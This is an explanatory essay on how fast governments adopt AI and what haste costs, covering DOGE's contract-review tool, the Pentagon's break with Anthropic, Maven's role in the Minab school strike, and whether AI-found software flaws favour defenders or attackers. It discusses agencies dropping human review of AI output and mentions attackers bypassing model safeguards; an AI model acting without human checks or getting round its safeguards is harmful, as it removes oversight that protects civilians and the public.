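Vague worries about AI can slow adoption further. Pahlka describes a health official who told researchers that certain programmes supplying data couldn't use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. She also feared that agencies would consult the public about their AI tools as they do on new regulations, a process that takes four years on average.

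That fear was about President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, although later OMB rules kept many of its structures. Even excluding NASA, agencies have since added about a thousand uses of AI, so the rules don't block everything. They may favour uses that nobody is likely to object to, such as summarising meetings, over ones that would change how an agency makes decisions.

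Incentives also discourage officials from adopting AI. If an AI system wrongly rejects a veteran's appeal, the mistake could make the news, but staff are rarely promoted for cutting the average waiting time by a month. Several technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings that a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment had mattered a great deal. The current administration has linked AI to job cuts, which gives staff another reason to hold back.

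A team with money and approval still needs usable data. Government records are often in incompatible systems or on paper, and offices have different rules for handling them. In a review of 25 agencies' plans for assessing racial equity, 21 reported serious problems with the data they needed. Pahlka traces these problems largely to laws that protect privacy or limit the paperwork the government can impose on the public. One of these laws, the Paperwork Reduction Act, also makes it harder to improve a tool after launch, because approval to survey its users can take six to nine months.

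Technical staff could solve some of these problems, but agencies struggle to hire them. In 2017, the security researcher Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. A personnel officer who didn't understand the programming terms on Cable's résumé rejected it and suggested that Cable first spend a few years selling computers at Best Buy. Cable got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in.

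Agencies therefore rely on contractors. Among projects that haven't yet reached deployment, in-house work and contracting are about equally common, but contractors are involved in 72 per cent of deployed ones. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building up their own skills on newer projects, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not turn them into working services. The fall in hiring makes the first explanation harder to believe.

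### Will the gap widen?

Vaintrob expects the gap in AI adoption between the federal government and the private sector to grow. Most of the causes of government delay are older than AI and will persist unless someone removes them. Firms will lose customers to competitors if they fall behind, and technology companies often get the best models early. A firm that uses AI well also earns money and gains experience that help it use the next system. More advanced AI may be especially hard for governments to adopt, because an agent that takes actions needs wider access to data and raises harder questions of responsibility than a chatbot that drafts text.

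Vaintrob adds that if capability grows faster than linearly, a government that stays a fixed time behind will face a growing difference in capability.

Vaintrob names three developments that could prevent this: the government could make adoption a top national priority, AI progress could stall, or the state could take more direct control of AI development. Vaintrob also suggests ways to speed up adoption without requiring agencies to take more risk, such as letting one agency reuse another's security approval, paying technical staff more, and standardising data. Vaintrob wants these measures taken early, partly because an agency that waits may later have to adopt AI in a rush.

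The forecast has held up only in part. Successive administrations have made adoption a priority, and staff at large agencies now have chatbots. But better access to chatbots doesn't remove the other causes of slow adoption, and the loss of technical staff has probably made one of them worse. The private sector is also less uniform than the argument implies. An agency may be years behind an AI company but roughly level with a regional insurer. The comparison with AI companies matters most when the government has to oversee them, but an insurer is a fairer benchmark for judging how well an agency handles claims.

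### What an 18-month lag costs

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. If the horizon doubles every *T* months and an agency uses models that are *L* months old, the newest models have a horizon 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as the agency's.

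METR originally estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months. At that rate, an 18-month lag produces a gap of about sixfold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months, which widens the gap to about 18-fold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth since 2024 at roughly tenfold a year, which implies a still shorter doubling time.

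| Doubling time | Gap with an 18-month lag | Gap with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 18 times | 2.6 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 2.8 times |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Suppose the newest model can complete half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. A model 18 months older could do the same for tasks of about two hours if the doubling time were seven months, but only about 40 minutes if it were 131 days. With steady doubling and a fixed lag, the ratio between the two models' task lengths stays the same while the difference in hours grows. The ratio grows only if progress accelerates or the government's lag gets longer. METR's shorter estimate is a sign of acceleration.

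*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. But METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress in skills relevant to AI research as still rapid and increasingly hard to measure.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. With an error of that size in the 131-day figure, the horizons of models released 18 months apart would differ by a factor of between 14 and 25. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. That matters less here,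 because an error that affected the old and new models equally would cancel out of the ratio between their horizons.

The practical effect of an 18-fold gap on office work is much less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projected one. If horizons on an agency's own work doubled only once a year, an 18-month lag would leave a 2.8-fold gap. That would still be a serious disadvantage, but good management could more plausibly make up for it.

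A more basic objection is that many agencies may not be using old models. Agencies now rent access to AI that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can add a new model without another round of procurement. Ueland welcomed this change because slow buying and security checks had often left agencies with outdated technology. If an agency gets a new model within weeks, the 18-month calculation greatly exaggerates how far behind its technology is.

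The objection is largely right about chatbots, although updates aren't always automatic because a major change to a system can still trigger a security review. It suggests that the longest delays are now in the way agencies work. An agency might get the newest model on the day of its release but gain very little from its ability to complete a day-long task, because staff are allowed to use it only for drafting letters. To gain more, the agency would have to connect the model to case records, decide which steps the model may take alone, and change the rules on who signs what.

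Those changes depend on managers, lawyers and legislators, so they don't get faster each time a model improves. AI could help with parts of them, for example by writing the code to connect old databases. The lag in processes will still be hard to measure, and the formula for models can't be used to estimate the loss it causes.

### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

USAi, a shared platform that gives US agencies access to several companies' AI models, is the clearest sign that the federal government is moving faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, launched it in August 2025 as a free way to experiment. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer says the platform spares agencies months of procurement and security approval, and contrasts it with the adoption of cloud computing,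 which took decades. He also says GSA is moving from several small pilots to wider operational use. If so, that shift began within about 14 months of the launch, though Palmer was promoting the platform and gave no usage figures.

Agencies now have to pay for USAi, according to a September report (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). OpenAI's government-wide deal for ChatGPT changed that same month from a flat fee to a charge based on use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Paid use will be better evidence than free use, because an agency that keeps paying presumably finds the tools valuable. But agencies start preparing their budgets 18 months ahead, which makes variable charges hard to plan for. Some agencies may ration the tools just as staff find more demanding uses for them.

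Use by staff also looks high in some places. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of employees at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, use language models. According to *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, Nextgov/FCW's write-up of a webcast, the State Department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI, and staff across the department use its own chatbot, StateChat. The write-up also cautions that familiarity doesn't necessarily mean confidence. Neither agency's figures show how often people use the tools or for what.

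Tools that do more than answer questions are at an earlier stage. The health department has the longest list in the federal inventory, but in June 2026 it was still planning a pilot to learn how employees used more sophisticated AI and what it would take to deploy it across the department (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*).

Orders from the top may speed up services for the public. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to direct people to federal services (Robles 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*), and Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it. An order can settle whether agencies take part, but Pahlka warns that telling an agency to do something doesn't help it do it. Agencies must already obey decades of mandates, and the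 new website will depend on the old systems behind it.

The late-2026 evidence makes it quite likely that access to AI and everyday use of it are growing faster than in 2024. The evidence is much weaker on whether agencies are changing their procedures, and it comes largely from officials and suppliers who have a reason to sound positive.

Faster adoption can also mean less checking. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person reviewing AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An adoption survey would count this as progress, even if the department had simply lost the people who would have caught the mistakes.

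## When governments adopt AI in a hurry

An agency that adopts AI slowly today is more likely to adopt it in a rush later, as Forethought warned in April 2025. After a crisis, or if an administration suddenly makes AI a priority, agencies would probably skimp on testing and security and have little time to develop their own tools. They would also have less bargaining power, because fewer companies might make the best models by then, and few officials could judge what those companies were selling. More capable models would also do more damage when they failed. Agencies that start early can make their mistakes on small projects and learn from them.

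Forethought thinks starting early can be risky too. Officials who get used to AI may stop noticing its risks, or want more automation than they can manage. It also suggests preparing for a possible rush, for example by organising teams of AI experts who could join agencies at short notice.

So far the evidence on haste consists of a few case reports, mostly American and mostly unhappy.

### DOGE's tools and its staff cuts

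President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut waste, and Elon Musk led it for its first four months. The sudden change of priorities is one of the triggers Forethought had in mind, although there was no crisis.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* reported in June 2025 that an engineer with no experience in health care or government had quickly built an AI tool for DOGE to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The tool gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters or so of each contract. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool flagged over 2,000 contracts as dispensable, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of those, though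 it was unclear how much the tool had influenced the decisions. The engineer said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and act on the results.

Most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the review and left so little time to test it. A better model would have misread fewer prices, but anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen a thousand identical figures. And no model can tell from a contract's opening pages whether a hospital needs the service.

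DOGE also introduced a tool meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. A lawyer who spent one hour checking each of those 100,000 rules would need about 55 years, so officials would be tempted to skip most of the checks. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that AI is well suited to finding outdated or redundant rules, but they object that the tool's sponsors had already decided they wanted deregulation, so nobody should expect neutral analysis from it. They are open critics of the administration, but their objection would apply to any government that used AI to justify a decision it had already made.

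In September 2025, Schneier and Sanders saw little sign of savings and few examples of successful automation. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) credits DOGE with showing that agencies could share data faster. However, several courts found that DOGE staff had gained access to private information without a legitimate need, which may have made agencies more reluctant to share data.

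The staff cuts probably did more lasting harm than the tools. Under President Biden, the government had planned to hire 750 people for AI and related work by September 2025. Brookings infers from the dates of job advertisements that many recent recruits were still on probation, and therefore easy to dismiss, when the mass cuts began in February 2025. It doesn't count how many AI specialists left. DOGE's changes also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for agencies, and halted a project to let people file taxes directly with the government. Some remaining employees saw AI as a threat to their jobs, and Brookings suspects that they quietly blocked pilots. If so, the rush reduced the government's ability to adopt AI later.

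### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department had to remove an AI system in a hurry. It had adopted the system, Anthropic's Claude, fairly carefully. Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, but for a long time it was also the only one.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

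In January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the company might cut off access during a future operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account that the department's leaders then realised they depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

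*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed up to August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
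| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California suspends these measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | The California judge rules the February and March measures unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
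| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Although civilian agencies had no part in the dispute, many cut off access to Claude within days, including the Treasury, the health department, Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the shared platform USAi. The State Department moved its chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended 13 months earlier than Sonnet 4.5's, according to Nextgov/FCW (2026).

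The work was harder inside the Pentagon. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its targeting software. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately delayed the change, and one agency's information chief expected a settlement before the deadline.

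Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline slipped from 27 August to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Contractors also had to find out whether software they had bought from other firms relied on Claude, which isn't always obvious to the user. But by September, officials expected to have all classified AI work on other systems by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). That would be about seven months after the ban, much sooner than the contractor had estimated. It is unclear whether the replacements do the work as well.

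The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. The California judge found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She also noted that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security just before declaring it a danger. The majority in Washington, applying a 2018 law on procurement security, accepted that the company might "manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer could do that in a future model even if it couldn't alter one already installed, but so could every other supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was itself no riskier than other models.

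The dispute continues, but for now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems. Even the California ruling left it free to choose its suppliers. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear the case.

Agencies lost Claude because its supplier and the government couldn't agree on terms and the government then extended the ban far beyond the disputed uses, not because the model had malfunctioned. Michael has a good point that an army shouldn't depend on a single company's consent. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with seven AI companies, which should help. If two suppliers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.25 per cent. But a second supplier is useful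 in an emergency only if its model already has security approval and staff can move their work to it quickly. Extra suppliers also don't protect an agency from its own government banning a tool overnight.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The military kept using Claude after the ban, including in the war with Iran that began the next day. The military's main AI targeting system there was Palantir's Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Judging how much of that speed came from AI would require knowing how many targets planners had prepared before the war and how fast they could have worked without Maven.

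On that first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review later told Bloomberg about flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's investigation for a partisan newsletter. Its headline is misleading because AI was only one of the problems the officials described. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the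 site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. Dario Amodei said in June that humans make such decisions, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Most of these accounts could be true together. Maven may have recommended the school based on old data, and an officer may have approved the strike without checking a recent image. In that case, the error would have started in the military's records, and the cuts might have removed people who would have caught it. But analysts could also have chosen the site before Maven processed it, or the software could have failed to use newer information it had. Only the Pentagon's findings could settle this. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported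 in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the inquiry began in March and that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon still hadn't published them in late November.

How much time a human had to make the final decision matters more than whether a human made it. The actual time per target isn't public, but if 50 officers had worked for a full 24 hours on 1,000 targets, they could have spent 72 minutes on each. Five officers would have had about seven minutes.

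Speed can also increase harm when accuracy stays the same. Suppose one target in 500 is a mistake. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make one mistake every five days on average, and can investigate it before the next. At 1,000 targets a day, it will make two mistakes daily and may repeat an error many times before anyone understands it, much as Robodebt did with debt notices. If a slower campaign would eventually have struck the same targets, the faster one may not cause more mistakes in total, but it leaves less chance to prevent the later ones.

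Maven may well have given the US military more capacity to strike, but on the reported facts, the military's capacity to check what it was striking didn't keep up. The military is mainly responsible for that, since commanders set the pace and the Pentagon decided how many people to keep for protecting civilians. How much the software contributed is still unknown.

### Has quick adoption ever gone well?

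The best example of rapid adoption may be GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. More than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used it within five months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms*. This shows that a very large organisation can give its staff AI quickly, but the figure doesn't measure whether their work improved, and it presumably includes people who tried the platform only once.

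The move away from Claude may be another quick success if the new systems perform well. So far, though, most public-sector tools with good evidence of benefit were introduced more slowly. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, tested its model for choosing hazardous-waste inspections in the field before using it nationwide. This pattern fits Forethought's argument, but careful agencies are also more likely to produce good evidence, so hurried successes may have gone unmeasured.

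### Why three cases can't give a failure rate

Journalists wrote about DOGE, Anthropic and Minab because the cases were dramatic. A licensing office that installed an AI tool in six weeks and had no trouble would rarely make the news. Suppose governments carry out 200 rushed AI projects and ten fail badly. If the press covers 80 per cent of the failures and 2 per cent of the successes, readers will hear of about eight failures and four successes. Two-thirds of the projects they hear about will have failed, compared with 5 per cent of all 200. If someone picked three of those twelve reported cases at random, all three would be failures about 25 per cent of the time.

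The three episodes also took place in one country under one administration, within about 18 months. They share leaders and policies, including deep staff cuts, so they aren't three independent tests of the effects of haste. Without similar but slower projects to compare them with, nobody can tell how many of the problems a longer timetable would have prevented.

The cases are more useful for showing how things go wrong than how often. At DOGE and probably in the Iran war, officials reduced human checking while AI increased the amount there was to check. People running a new project can watch for that whatever the failure rate is. To estimate the rate, auditors could pick 200 uses at random from the federal inventory, record how quickly each agency had introduced its tool, and follow what happened. If ten failed, the true rate would probably be between about 3 and 9 per cent. But the inventory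 leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where a failure can do the most harm.

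## Whether governments gain as much as attackers

A government that adopts AI promptly and uses it carefully may still be no safer, because the people it is trying to stop can use AI too. One counterargument is that anyone who expects AI to help criminals, terrorists and hostile states a great deal should, to be consistent, expect it to help the police and security services too, unless something makes the gains very unequal.

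### When equal gains leave safety unchanged

Suppose a defender faces 100 independent attacks a year and blocks each with probability 0.99. The chance of stopping all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If AI doubles the attacks to 200 and the defender gets no better, that chance falls to 13 per cent. Getting back to 37 per cent takes a blocking probability of 0.995, which halves the share of attacks that get through. To keep the same chance of stopping every attack, the defender has to cut that share in proportion to the rise in attacks, so 1,000 attacks a year would require a blocking probability of 0.999.

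"Equal uplift" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose AI lets criminals launch twice as many attacks, and lets the defender's analysts examine twice as many alerts with the same care as before. Both sides have doubled their output, yet each attack still has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, so the defender should expect two successful attacks a year instead of one. Safety stays the same only if the analysts also make half as many mistakes per alert. (Real attacks aren't independent. A defender who has seen an attack once can often block the copies, while a flaw nobody knows about can defeat hundreds of defenders on the same day.)

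The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or withstand the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of invasions and cyber attacks in which growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) explains why this happens in cyber attacks. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but each piece of software has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find them all.

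Suppose, for example, that a government and an attacker search separately for flaws in a program that has 20 of them. Both have the same probability of finding any given flaw, and AI raises that probability equally for both.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Flaws the attacker can use if the defender repairs all it finds | If the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
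| 90% | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10.0 |

When the defender repairs everything, better tools hurt it up to 50 per cent and help it after that, but when it repairs only half, they never start to help. Whether AI eventually favours the defender therefore depends heavily on repair, which is slower than searching and relies more on people. Software also keeps changing, as Murphy and Stone point out, and a repair can introduce a new flaw.

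*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. It replies to an essay that made an argument some people find reassuring, that death rates from war show no obvious long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. Nuclear missiles, for example, are very hard to stop, yet they have never killed anyone in war, largely because their owners fear retaliation. That fear does little to restrain an attacker who is anonymous or wants to die.

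### What each side has in its favour

Attackers don't have procurement rules, so a gang can use a new model on the day it comes out. Attackers can also use unreliable tools. A program that breaks in once in 20 attempts may be very useful to a criminal who can run it all night, but a hospital can't install software fixes that crash its systems one time in 20.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists these arguments and tests them in live contests, where AI agents attacked their opponents' systems and defended their own. Defence counted as successful only if the system kept running. On the strictest measures, attackers' and defenders' success did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is some evidence against the idea that attackers must win, but all the agents worked under the same constraints, and defenders did not need a manager's approval to install updates, as they might in a hospital.

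*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) identifies a more persistent difference. An attacker who finds a flaw only has to exploit it, whereas a defender has to write a repair, test it and install it. Suppose an exploit and a repair each take ten days to write, and testing and installing the repair takes another 20. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the attacker needs one day instead of ten, but the defender needs 21 instead of 30, a speedup of only about 1.4 times.

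Many organisations were already poorly defended. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Such firms have often escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. If AI can carry out most of an attack, poorer targets become worth attacking too. Public bodies can be just as exposed. One analysis partly blamed internal politics and weak management for the highly damaging attack on the US Office of Personnel Management.

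Governments have advantages too. They can arrest suspects, tap phones with a warrant, seize servers and order companies to hand over records, and they have far more money than any gang. A plot also usually has several steps, each of which could give it away, so even an attacker who needs to succeed only once has to go unnoticed at every step. If the police have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each of six steps, they discover 74 per cent of plots. If AI raises that chance to 30 per cent, they discover 88 per cent, and the share they miss falls by more than half.

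But the same technology could make attackers harder to identify. Investigators have traced many cyber attacks through human habits, such as reusing old code, and some of those clues may disappear when AI writes the code. Hostile states also have money and intelligence services of their own, and their hackers rarely have to worry about arrest.

### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can influence whether defenders or attackers benefit more from a model by choosing who gets it first. By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, so it gave the model only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

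Anthropic said in a May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic's terms excluded Chinese and Russian firms, which made a comparison possible. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that the firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded firms. Human researchers whom the model displaced moved to other code, so outsiders also benefited somewhat. Anthropic chose large American firms rather than picking at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Still, the result is direct evidence that early access can help defenders a lot, at least until attackers have a similar model.

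Anthropic has since widened the benefit without giving customers direct access to the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), business customers can have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack.

Criminals are already using AI to look for software flaws. In May, The Next Web reported that a group with a record of large attacks had used AI to prepare another. Google discovered the flaw the group planned to exploit, told the software's maker and prevented the attack. This is one case, and successful attackers don't publish their methods, so it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders usually win.

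### How quickly people repair the flaws

By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had repaired 75 of them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) gives newer totals, which cover flaws of every severity up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
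|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects, checked or not | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

About 12 per cent of the reported flaws had been repaired. VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a lower figure of 217 repairs and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 counts only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher figure of 629 includes every repair Anthropic knows about. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

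Both totals also leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own software. There may be far more of these, because a company can order its engineers to fix its own code. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Some of the reports that haven't led to a fix don't need one. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. A false report takes Anthropic very little effort to produce, but a volunteer may spend hours on it. The company has committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, though The Next Web notes that credits for using a model mostly help projects that already have people to run it.

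A repair protects only those who install it. Data from before the recent surge in AI discoveries suggest that most organisations were already slow:

- The credit-rating firm Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for other flaws, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026).
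- The telecoms company Verizon put the median at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those in active use, down from 38 per cent.

The two medians differ because they come from different samples and methods, but both are much too long. Pogorelec (2026) reports that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure.

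Meanwhile, the number of security patches to install is rising. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Each disclosure helps organisations that update promptly, but attackers can use it to find weaknesses in the systems of those that don't.

So far, few of the flaws that AI has found seem to have led to attacks. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) puts the share at 1% for July. In November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. A VulnCheck researcher concluded in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is encouraging, but some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers may not have had models as good as the defenders'.

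Defenders would do better still to remove whole classes of flaws before anyone finds them. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Human experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel. A proof rules out every attack that depends on breaking the property it covers, however capable the attacker's AI, so it comes close to the bottom row of the first table. It does not cover other properties or the rest of the system, and it does not stop an official from giving away a password.

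### How long a head start lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind comparable closed models in cyber attack and defence. In its earlier evaluations, the lag was six to ten months. If writing a patch takes two weeks and the median organisation then needs 107 days to install it, half of organisations are still exposed after about four months. By then, at the short end of the estimate, attackers could download an open-weight model comparable to the closed ones.

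This comparison is rough. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that the lag between release dates isn't the same as the time attackers need to switch to a new model or the time defenders need to get protection working, neither of which has been measured. Attackers might also shorten the head start by stealing a closed model or bypassing its safeguards.

*The Oracle's Gambit* simulates a developer's choice of how to release a model and finds that giving defenders access first is the developer's best option in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. Language models estimated the inputs, so the percentages deserve little weight. The paper is more persuasive in its reasoning that defenders need to start earlier if they need longer to turn a new capability into protection.

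Governments can help defenders use the time. The US has a 30-day early access programme for new models, and in July the White House announced a clearinghouse to check AI-found flaws, rank them and send them to the people who can repair them. The clearinghouse addresses the sorting problem that has overwhelmed volunteers, but people still have to write and install the repairs. Thirty days is short compared with either median time for installing repairs.

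Other countries can't count on the same head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the benefit goes to defenders who can get, afford and run the best systems, and that another state can cut off their access. A state can also cut off its own access, as the American government did when it ordered its agencies to stop using Claude.

### Why biological weapons are different

Repairing software is slow, but once someone has written a repair, it can be copied at almost no cost. Immunity can't be distributed to eight billion people this way. Even when a vaccine is possible, people have to develop, test and manufacture it, then persuade others to take it. Fist and Khan, of the US think tank IFP, think defenders could keep the advantage in cyber security by finding flaws early, but consider this much more difficult in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a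 study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

The harm from a single failure also differs. A successful cyber attack might shut down a hospital's computer systems for weeks, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world by itself. Blocking 99 per cent of attacks might therefore be enough for cyber attacks but nowhere near enough for engineered viruses.

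AI has made progress on some of the relevant skills. Fist and Khan cite research in which models designed working viral genomes, and other research in which models answered questions about complex laboratory procedures much better than human virologists did. Answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, and a working virus is not necessarily dangerous. But these results weaken the assumption that AI will help only with the easy parts.

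Murphy and Stone note that a cyber attack needs only a laptop, while making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. Governments can inspect laboratories and require companies that make DNA to check their orders, which gives them an advantage they don't have against hackers. AI could help by screening every order, and wastewater monitoring could detect an outbreak sooner. But governments have to pay for most of these measures before anything goes wrong, and they spent too little on them before COVID-19. The challenge is therefore only partly answered in biology. AI may well help both sides, but the defenders' gains depend on factories, clinics and budgets.

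### Why persuasion is different again
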